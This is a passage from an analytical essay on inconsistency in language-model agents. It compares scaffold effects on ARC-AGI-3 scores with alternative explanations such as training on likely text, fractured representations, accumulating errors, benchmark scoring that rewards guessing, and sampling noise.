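f(x) = g(r(x)),

where r selects modules for the input x and g combines their outputs. Suppose that one module would answer 10 and another 20, and that a small change in wording moves the router's preference for the first from 51 to 49 percent. A router that picks only the preferred module changes the answer from 10 to 20. One that mixes the outputs in proportion changes it from 14.9 to 15.1.

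AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues found that one of their models improved when the router used two experts per token instead of one, but that performance fell on average as they added more. They suggest that using many experts dilutes their specialities. The researchers could use their existing models to test how mixing experts affects consistency, by rewording questions and recording whether the router chose different experts and whether the answers changed when it did.

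### One model in two scaffolds

Changing the scaffold around a single model has a much larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to discover both the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *Results* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026. It used a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard scaffold it scored 70.3 percent, an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

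The adapted scaffold changes what the model keeps between actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard scaffold discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

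OpenAI's version keeps the reasoning and replaces the history with a summary when it gets too long, a technique called compaction. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI observed that the model spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, using non-public games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

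| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, adapted scaffold | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

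Extra computing can't explain the gain, because the adapted scaffold cost less at every setting. With no reasoning effort at all, it beat the standard scaffold at maximum effort and was still cheaper. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* sums up the comparison as the same weights with different scaffolding. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.)

The table also contains some evidence about consistency. If the score were the share of games solved, the adapted scaffold's six shortfalls from 100 percent would add up to 10 percent, so the model would have solved the same games, at least 90 percent of the total, at all six settings. With the standard scaffold, it could have solved at most 17.5 percent of the games at all six. The real score also depends on efficiency, and changing the reasoning effort isn't the same as repeating a run, but the model's success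 was clearly much steadier when it kept its reasoning.

This is some of the best evidence for the faculty proposal, since Buckner links poor memory to goals lost in long conversations. However, the standard scaffold also had a memory, in the form of notes that the model chose to carry forward. GPT-6 Astra used these skilfully, inventing a compact notation for the positions of objects and the steps of its plans. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of memory, and the adapted scaffold's kind preserves reasoning that the model might not have written down. This may also be why the standard scaffold did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. A model that can't reason privately may put more of its reasoning into notes, which the scaffold keeps.

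Another explanation for the gain is that OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so discarding it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a second model without retained reasoning and test both models in both scaffolds. OpenAI reports only the combined gain in score from retained reasoning and compaction.

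According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold by saying that a common setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but finding out what a component does requires varying the scaffold.

Other ARC-AGI-3 results show how hard it is to attribute an agent's score to one component. Strands Agents, a maker of scaffold software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its scaffold, compared with the model's published score of 30.16 percent. The difference shows that the scaffold worked as a whole, but not which part was responsible. By contrast, ARC Prize's announcement of its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize (2026) describes a winning entry whose best run used none of the extra components its author had built.

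*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The agent scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component. If these choices depend on one another, removing parts one at a time will give a poor estimate of what each contributes.

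### The case for more structure

According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method beats every other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Salatiello argues from this that AI needs specialised modules for particular problems instead of one general learner.

The inference is weak, because the average includes problems nobody needs to solve, in which the past has no connection with the future. The problems people care about have a lot in common, so one learner could do well on nearly all of them. A collection of modules is also a learning method, so the theorem applies to it too. Even if the argument worked, it would support modules for particular subjects, whereas Buckner wants general ones.

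Salatiello also argues that each part of a modular system receives only the information relevant to its job, so irrelevant changes can't affect it. Suppose a travel agent's booking module receives only the date and the hours between which the customer wants to leave. It will treat "Friday morning" and "Friday AM" the same way, as long as the module that reads the message converts both into the same hours. Any variation has to come from the reading module, which makes it easier to find and perhaps to fix.

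Wheeler and Jeunen add that engineers can retrain or upgrade one module without rebuilding the whole agent. This would make repairs easier, but an upgrade can also make the agent inconsistent over time. If the company replaces the module that calculates refunds, the agent may contradict what it told a customer last week.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum wants to give AI a different structure. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, blames scaling for the uneven abilities of language models. In December 2025, for instance, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a difficult mathematics contest for high school students but answered fewer than 75 percent of questions correctly in a contest for third and fourth graders. Tenenbaum would start with a system that models the world and estimates the value of each action, roughly as

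value(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × reward(s) − cost(a),

where P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s.

In this design, a language model translates what people say into a probabilistic program, code that describes possible situations and how likely they are. A separate procedure then updates the probabilities based on the evidence. If the procedure calculates them exactly, it can never make rain and wind together more probable than rain. If the agent always chooses the action with the highest value, its choices can't form a cycle while the values stay the same.

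This proposal gives the clearest reason of any here to expect logical consistency, but the guarantee holds only within one program. If the language model translates two wordings of a question into different programs, those programs can give different answers even if each is coherent. The same difficulty arises when a model translates a request for an external planner. The agent also needs a source of rewards. If that source is the language model, its estimate of how much a customer values a window seat, for example, may change with the wording of the question. Tenenbaum acknowledges that researchers have so far built only small prototypes of the key pieces.

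### The Bitter Lesson

On the extreme reading of Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, progress comes from scale alone, and all this structure is a waste of effort. As Buckner describes this reading, the real progress from the chess computer Deep Blue to AlphaGo came from applying more computation to more data, and the knowledge that people programmed in was irrelevant or even made the systems worse at new tasks.

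The history of planning scaffolds fits this reading, since a single call to Gemini 3 Flash did better than six coordinated copies of GPT-4. The results on ARC-AGI-3 fit it less well, because changing the scaffold improved GPT-6 Astra's score far more than extra reasoning did.

Buckner thinks a better reading of the essay favours structures that turn additional computation into better performance. Researchers can test whether a component does this by giving an agent more computation, with and without the component, and checking whether the component's advantage grows. They can also compare stronger and weaker models. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and the adapted scaffold added 37 to GPT-6 Astra's and 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's. The last two gains could not have been much larger, since the scores had reached the top of the scale. The comparison is rough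 because the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the public games, but this kind of memory seems to help stronger models at least as much. An external planner fails the same test, since it greatly helped GPT-5.4 but not Gemini.

Both sides can claim GPT-6 Astra's notation as a success. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it was "extraordinarily" vindicating to see the model build them. He added that the key question is how robust the ability is. But ARC Prize says the model generated the notation for itself while playing. A follower of Sutton could reply that the symbols are useful and that training produced them without anyone designing a module for them.

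### The model underneath

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that a scaffold can make an agent stable. They argue that the agent keeps four defects of the language model no matter how much memory or how many tools engineers add. The model is stateless, meaning it retains nothing between calls. Its output is partly random, small changes in wording can change its answers, and it deals with the world only through descriptions in tokens. Perrier and Bennett conclude that it is hard to say whether two sessions involve the same agent.

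They accept that adding earlier messages to the prompt makes an agent more consistent. But the model remains stateless, so they think any apparent persistence depends on how someone selects and summarises the text. If the summary leaves out a decision, the agent may reverse it.

A stateless part can belong to a system that has a state. A logic gate in a computer chip retains nothing, since its output depends only on its current inputs. But if an engineer connects two gates of the right kind so that each one's output feeds into the other, the pair can store a bit. A scaffold similarly feeds a model's output back to it, so the agent has a state even though the model has none.

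Perrier and Bennett give the example of a corporation. It has no body, but stable practices such as the law allow people to identify it as the same corporation over time, and its contracts remain in force when staff leave. An agent could likewise rely on fixed procedures for recording and honouring its decisions, even if every call to the model started afresh.

The objections about randomness and wording are stronger, because feeding text back can enlarge a small difference instead of removing it. If an odd choice of words enters the notes, the agent rereads it in every later session. How much this matters depends on the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on repeated questions without any scaffold, so random sampling doesn't always make answers unstable. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring properties such as persistence and consistency before,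 during and after an agent's deployment, which would show how much of the defects remains in a particular agent.

### Faculty or tool

A notes file serves some of the functions of memory, but one might call it a tool, like a diary. The label matters only if it leads to different predictions. One difference is whether the agent has to decide to use the component. People recognise a friend without deciding to consult their memory, but they can forget to look in a diary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more than half of the questions in one of Anthropic's tests without first reading its notes, so the notes worked like a diary. Retained reasoning is closer to human memory in this respect, because the model receives it without having to decide to look it up.

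Another difference is how widely the part affects behaviour. If someone learns that a client has moved to York, they will use the new address on parcels, mention York in conversation and expect the client to be late for a meeting in Leeds. Researchers could change one line in an agent's notes and check whether all the related behaviour changes. If only its answers to direct questions about the address change, the agent is looking up its notes without using them more generally.

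Researchers could also swap the notes of two agents, one running on Claude and the other on Gemini, after each has built up months of notes about its decisions and the reasons for them. If Claude then makes the decisions that Gemini used to make, the consistency came mainly from the notes. If Claude keeps deciding as before, the consistency came mainly from the weights, much as K.C. kept a stable character without any memories of his past. Swapping retained reasoning would be harder, because OpenAI keeps it hidden and trains its own models to continue it.

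## Other explanations of systematic failure

Premise 4 of the faculty proposal is that missing faculties alone explain why language models are inconsistent. There are at least seven other explanations. Some would make added faculties unnecessary, while others are compatible with the proposal because they explain why a faculty is weak or why its weakness matters.

### Training on likely text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that some failures of language models arise because training shapes them to predict the next word of internet text, and people then use them for other tasks. They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

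One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was unlikely. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97 percent of the time for likely answers and 53 percent for unlikely ones. The rarity of the task also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being exactly planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

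One way to understand this is through Bayes' rule:

P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | answer) × P(answer).

Suppose a model's imperfect reading of the letters favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 5 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary text. Overall, the model then favours the wrong sentence by 4 to 1. Taking account of how common a sentence is makes sense when interpreting a mumbled remark, but in a cipher the letters alone determine the answer.

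The same tendency can make a model inconsistent when one version of a question has a more common answer than another. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string, but also answered 30 for a string of 29. The number 30 appears much more often in text than 29.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. The rarity of the task mattered much less than in the earlier tests, but still had an effect on harder problems. For example, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order when every word began with the letter i. It could also make up for rarity by using more tokens. It formed acronyms from the first letters of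 words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent, but used far more tokens for the second letters. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the effect may now be smaller.

This explanation and the faculty proposal differ on what would help. If this explanation is right, adding a memory or a planner should leave the gap between likely and unlikely answers roughly unchanged, while a program that decodes the cipher should remove it. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding parts that involve no probabilistic judgment, such as modules that run Python code. Such a module would be a tool, like an external plan checker, rather than a human-like faculty.

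However, people also feel drawn to familiar responses and can often resist them. In the Stroop task, they feel an urge to read the word RED but can still name the blue ink it is printed in. A defender of Buckner could say that training on likely text makes a model favor the common sentence, and that the model produces it because it lacks the executive control to override that tendency.

### Many local rules instead of one general rule

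Othello is a board game in which players capture a line of pieces by trapping it between two of their own. Researchers trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. As Millière and Buckner describe, its internal activity came to contain a map of the board. When researchers changed the map, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which suggests it had learned how the game works.

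Later research found that the model updated its map using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but usually give the right result together. One rule is that if someone has just played on square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. A person would learn one rule about trapped lines and apply it anywhere on the board.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that conventional training has this effect in general. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network stores one concept, such as addition, as several disconnected copies, and entangled if abilities that should be independent interfere with each other. They compare such a network to badly organised software with slightly different versions of the same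 procedure in different files, so that a programmer who corrects one version leaves the mistakes in the others.

Kumar and colleagues' main demonstration uses a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network produced each picture by calculating a colour for every position. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network in the conventional way to draw the same skull, and the two pictures were practically identical. But the Picbreeder network used the same internal patterns for both sides of the face, and changing one of its weights could alter the height of the mouth and still leave a recognisable skull. The second network did not represent the skull as symmetrical until its last layer, and changing its weights produced meaningless distortions.

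The evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but it got 10 all three times when it added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but it failed all three times to do the same with the words of a sentence.

Local rules could also explain a pattern in *Humanity's First Exam*. When a leading model failed any of the four variants of a question, it usually failed only one, and different models tended to fail the same one. If a model lacked a general faculty that the question required, it should have trouble with all four. A gap between local rules might affect only one variant, and models trained on similar text might have gaps in the same places. Training on likely text could also produce this pattern, because an unlikely answer would be unlikely for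 every model. Kelly and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The two accounts differ on how widely a repair would help. If GPT-3 had separate rules for counting stationery and counting birds, training it to count birds might not help it count bricks. If it lacked a general faculty for counting, adding one should improve all its counting at once.

A weakness of this explanation is that good behaviour can't refute it. The conventionally trained network drew the skull almost perfectly, so a network can be fractured and still give consistent answers wherever it has had enough training. Kumar and colleagues accept that signs of fracture in a model's behaviour can fade as models grow, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the birds. They may be right to expect that the fractures will remain and cause trouble where training examples are sparse.

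*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary training can produce well-organised representations. In its experiments, small transformers trained on sequences generated by five hidden processes. Each token combined one output from every process, and nothing in the data indicated that there were five. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states together, but only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 to track each process separately. The networks ended up using about 10. Even when the processes depended on one another, so that separate tracking made predictions worse, the networks began by tracking them separately and added dimensions later.

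This is evidence against entanglement, at least in small networks trained on artificial data. It is less informative about fracture, because Shai and colleagues did not test whether a network would reuse one representation of a concept in different contexts. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment closer to that question, in which a transformer trained on simple computer programs began with shallow rules tied to particular content but eventually learned a general method for keeping track of variables.

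Engineers may be able to encourage such changes. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues trained a transformer to do division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers return to 0 after 96. Networks usually memorise the practice problems long before they can solve new ones. The researchers trained a second network to detect regular patterns in the transformer's activity, and trained the transformer to make its activity easier for the second network to compress. With the best version of the method, the transformer learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. If the method works on language models, engineers could make the models more general by changing their training, without adding a module to the finished agent.

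Kumar and colleagues also describe something like a missing faculty. They think people avoid fractured knowledge partly by ignoring what they are not ready to learn, and partly by reorganising what they already know, as when someone realises that two maps show the same place. They see no clear equivalent in language models. The human process resembles the reflection on Buckner's list, but it works during learning. A reflection module added to a finished agent could catch some contradictions, but it could not join up the model's fractured knowledge unless it also changed the model's weights.

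### Small errors that accumulate

A model that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to s is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s = 0.5, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time reaches about 7 steps. At 99 percent it reaches 69, and at 99.9 percent it reaches 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that a small improvement at each step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

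To separate carrying out a plan from making one, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total is 12 after the first word and 7 after the second. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without reasoning, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

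The models' accuracy at each step also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible reasons, the growing length of the text and the influence of the models' own mistakes. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes when the record contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A possible reason is that models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to be followed by more errors.

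The result with the error-free record counts against the faculty proposal. If models drifted because they lacked executive control, they should drift even when the record contains no mistakes. Smaller models did, but the largest ones hardly drifted over 100 turns, although nobody had added a control module. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Under the faculty proposal, the remedy is more memory, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning. But on ARC-AGI-3, keeping the model's earlier reasoning seemed to help a great deal. The difference may be that a game's history contains discoveries the model still needs, while in the adding task the model needed only the correct total.

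Reasoning also protected models from self-conditioning. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when the record had no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reward-based training may direct models toward completing the task rather than producing the most likely continuation of the text. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the record left out their earlier reasoning. Telling a model without reward-based training to check its answers did not completely solve the problem. When models had to add many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

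So self-conditioning may be a minor problem for current reasoning models, but the arithmetic of long tasks still applies to them, and by the same arithmetic monitoring could be very useful. If a model is 99 percent accurate at each step and catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9 percent, and it can complete 693 steps instead of 69 with a 50 percent chance of success. The explanation fits the faculty proposal in this respect, because poor monitoring leaves small mistakes uncorrected and they accumulate into large failures.

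### Imitating many authors

The blend of authors in a model's training text, which led Buckner to call language models "agent smoothies", could explain incompatible opinions even if each author was perfectly consistent. The probability of an answer would be

P(answer | prompt) = Σₐ P(author a | prompt) × P(answer | author a, prompt),

where the sum is over the kinds of author the model can imitate.

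Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars. Shopkeepers oppose the plan 90 percent of the time, and cyclists support it just as often. If a user mentions a delivery van, the model might give the shopkeepers a weight of 0.8 and the cyclists 0.2. The probability that its answer opposes the plan is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the user mentions a bicycle instead and the weights are reversed, the probability falls to 0.26. The model seems inconsistent, although only the weights have changed and each group's views have stayed the same.

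This explanation fits the contrast between facts and choices in Yang and colleagues' study. Most authors agree about plain facts, so it makes little difference which of them a model imitates. Authors disagree about personal choices, and the models usually conceded on those. The explanation doesn't cover why the models also conceded on hard logic puzzles, where the problem was that many of them could not find the answer. Sinha and colleagues cite studies in which larger models' personalities shifted more during long conversations, and they suggest that self-conditioning is a drift towards a personality that makes errors.

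The main difficulty is that almost any change of answer could count as a change of author, so the explanation needs a prediction that could turn out false. One possible prediction is that opinions should change together. If mentioning a delivery van makes the model write like a shopkeeper, it should also change the model's views on parking charges and business taxes. If the model simply lacks stable preferences, its answers to different questions might instead vary independently.

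Buckner attributes the inconsistency to both the blend and the missing faculties. The blend supplies the incompatible opinions, and without memories or goals of its own, the model has no lasting reason to keep to one of them. The two explanations conflict only over how to fix the inconsistency. Posttraining pushes a model towards a single character, the helpful assistant. If it can make that character stable, the model may not need a memory module to keep its opinions consistent.

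### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts. The first is that pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none. To generate a true statement, a model must in effect reject the false alternatives, so if it can't tell true from false, it will sometimes produce false statements. They prove that the rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the model's error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are the hardest, since no pattern connects them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should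 get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

The second part explains why models guess instead of admitting that they don't know. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1 percent chance of being right raises its expected score by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to cautious ones, so training on their preferences can also reward confidence.

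Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering with confidence p is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure expects to lose a point by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. One that is 95 percent sure expects to gain half a point.

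Models tend to present their mistakes confidently. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt in 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. This difference was of little use for spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. When questions left out essential information, only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing. If someone asks when the king died without saying which king, a model that picks one without saying so may pick a different king next time, and the two answers will seem to contradict each other.

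These results don't show that scoring is the cause. A model that could not detect its own uncertainty would also sound confident when it was wrong. Kalai and colleagues support their claim with mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, not by training the same model under two scoring rules. Such an experiment would help decide between the explanations. If scoring is the cause, penalties for wrong answers should teach the model to hold back when it is unsure. If the model can't monitor its uncertainty, penalties might make it hold back more often, but as often on questions it would have answered correctly as on those it would have gotten wrong.

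Existing evidence favours the first outcome. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are accurate, and Yax and colleagues trained small models to predict their own accuracy fairly well. Scoring may therefore explain why metacognition is weak. A model is unlikely to learn to act on its uncertainty if every test rewards it for answering regardless. This explanation identifies the same problem as the faculty proposal, but the remedy would be different training instead of a new module.

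However, guessing does not explain all inconsistency. For example, when a user argues a model out of preferring one holiday to another, the model was not guessing at a correct answer, because there isn't one.

### Random sampling and rounding

Random sampling changes a model's answer more often when the model spreads its probability more widely across possible answers. The chance that two independent runs agree is Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, two runs agree 98 percent of the time. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, they agree less than 0.3 percent of the time.

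Even at a temperature of zero, rounding can change a model's answer, because it makes the result of a calculation depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.1 to 1,000 and then subtracts 1,000, it gets 0, because the first step rounds 1,000.1 to 1,000. If it subtracts 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A real computer makes far smaller errors, but they can still change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

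This kind of variation can occur in a model with every faculty on Buckner's list. Millière and Buckner note that users can change the temperature and other sampling settings, which distorts estimates of a model's confidence based on how often it repeats an answer. A company that tests two models at different temperatures might mistake a difference in settings for a difference in reliability.

But sampling doesn't explain why a model is unsure or wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D appears in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 each time, but the correct answer is 1. Sampling explains why the answers varied, but not why all ten were wrong. Similarly, about half of the shortfall in *Humanity's First Exam* came from questions that a model failed on every try. And when Sinha and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, the trends in their adding task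 stayed the same.

Engineers can easily test this explanation by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the order of calculation, so that the same prompt always produces the same output. Any inconsistency that remains, such as giving in to a user's objection or abandoning a goal, needs another explanation.

### Tests that hide competence

DeepSeek-V3 probably had trouble counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK because it never received the individual letters. Its tokenizer divides the word into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word letter by letter in its reasoning trace and counted correctly. The task therefore tested both counting and knowledge of how the tokens are spelled.

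DeepSeek-V3's performance on this occasion may therefore have hidden its competence, meaning its underlying ability to count, much as a tired speaker may muddle a sentence despite knowing the grammar.

A test can underestimate a model by making demands unrelated to the capacity being tested. Transformers once seemed almost completely unable to produce sentence structures they hadn't seen in training. Later research traced much of this failure to accidental patterns in the benchmark, such as a link between a structure and its position in a sentence. When researchers removed these patterns, the models improved significantly. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that incidental task demands can mask the abilities of smaller models.

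A test can also overestimate a model. Its questions may have appeared in the training text, or the model may have learned a superficial cue that usually gives the right answer. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the numbers in a popular school mathematics benchmark lowered models' scores. This is a problem for the faculty proposal's critics too, because a good score doesn't prove that a model has the faculty the test was meant to measure.

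If poor testing explains a failure, clearer instructions or a more suitable format should remove it without any new module. But it can be hard to tell whether a change improves the test or the agent. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning. This result is consistent with saying either that the standard scaffold hid the model's competence or that the adapted scaffold gave it a memory it lacked.

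Another difficulty is that consistency is a matter of performance. A traveller whose refund request succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday gains nothing from the agent's underlying competence. But the distinction between competence and performance does affect the choice of remedy. A model that can't apply the refund policy needs further training or better information, whereas if it can but sometimes doesn't, engineers need to find out what interferes.

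The interference may come from inside the model. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, and that knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override this mechanism when that knowledge conflicts with the conclusion. Such a model has the competence to reason logically but lacks control over when to use it. This is close to Buckner's claim about executive function, although human reasoning shows the same kind of content effect.

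Researchers can look for hidden competence by examining a model's internal activity, but these methods can be misleading. Millière and Buckner discuss simple classifiers trained to detect whether a model internally represents a statement as true. Such classifiers did worse than chance on the negations of the statements, apparently because they had learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as whether a statement is simple and positive. Finding information about truth inside a model is therefore not enough to show that the model has consistent beliefs.

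### Which explanations compete with the faculty proposal

Random sampling and poor test conditions are the most direct alternatives to the proposal. If they fully explain the failures, the model may lack nothing, and a new module would be the wrong repair. Local rules and training on likely text are also alternatives, because they predict failures that depend on a question's content rather than on how much memory or control it requires. But better control might stop a model from giving the likelier answer when it is wrong, and reflection during learning might merge local rules.

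The other three explanations fit the proposal better. Accumulated errors do more damage when monitoring is weak, and scoring that rewards guessing could keep monitoring weak. A model that blends many authors needs something to hold it to one point of view. In each case, though, better training might work as well as an added module.

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each explanation would account for each kind of inconsistency if it were true.

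| Explanation | Same question repeated | Rewording | Logical contradictions | Across sessions | Drifting from a purpose | Relation to the faculty proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing faculties | Little | Partly | Partly | Well | Well | |
| Training on likely text | Little | Well | Partly | Little | Little | Mostly competes |
| Many local rules | Little | Well | Well | Little | Little | Mostly competes |
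| Accumulated errors | Partly, on long tasks | Little | Partly | Little | Well | Fits |
| Imitating many authors | Partly | Well, for opinions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fits |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little | Fits, with a different cure |
| Random sampling and rounding | Well | Little | Little | Well, without stored notes | Partly | Competes |
| Tests that hide competence | Little | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly | Competes |
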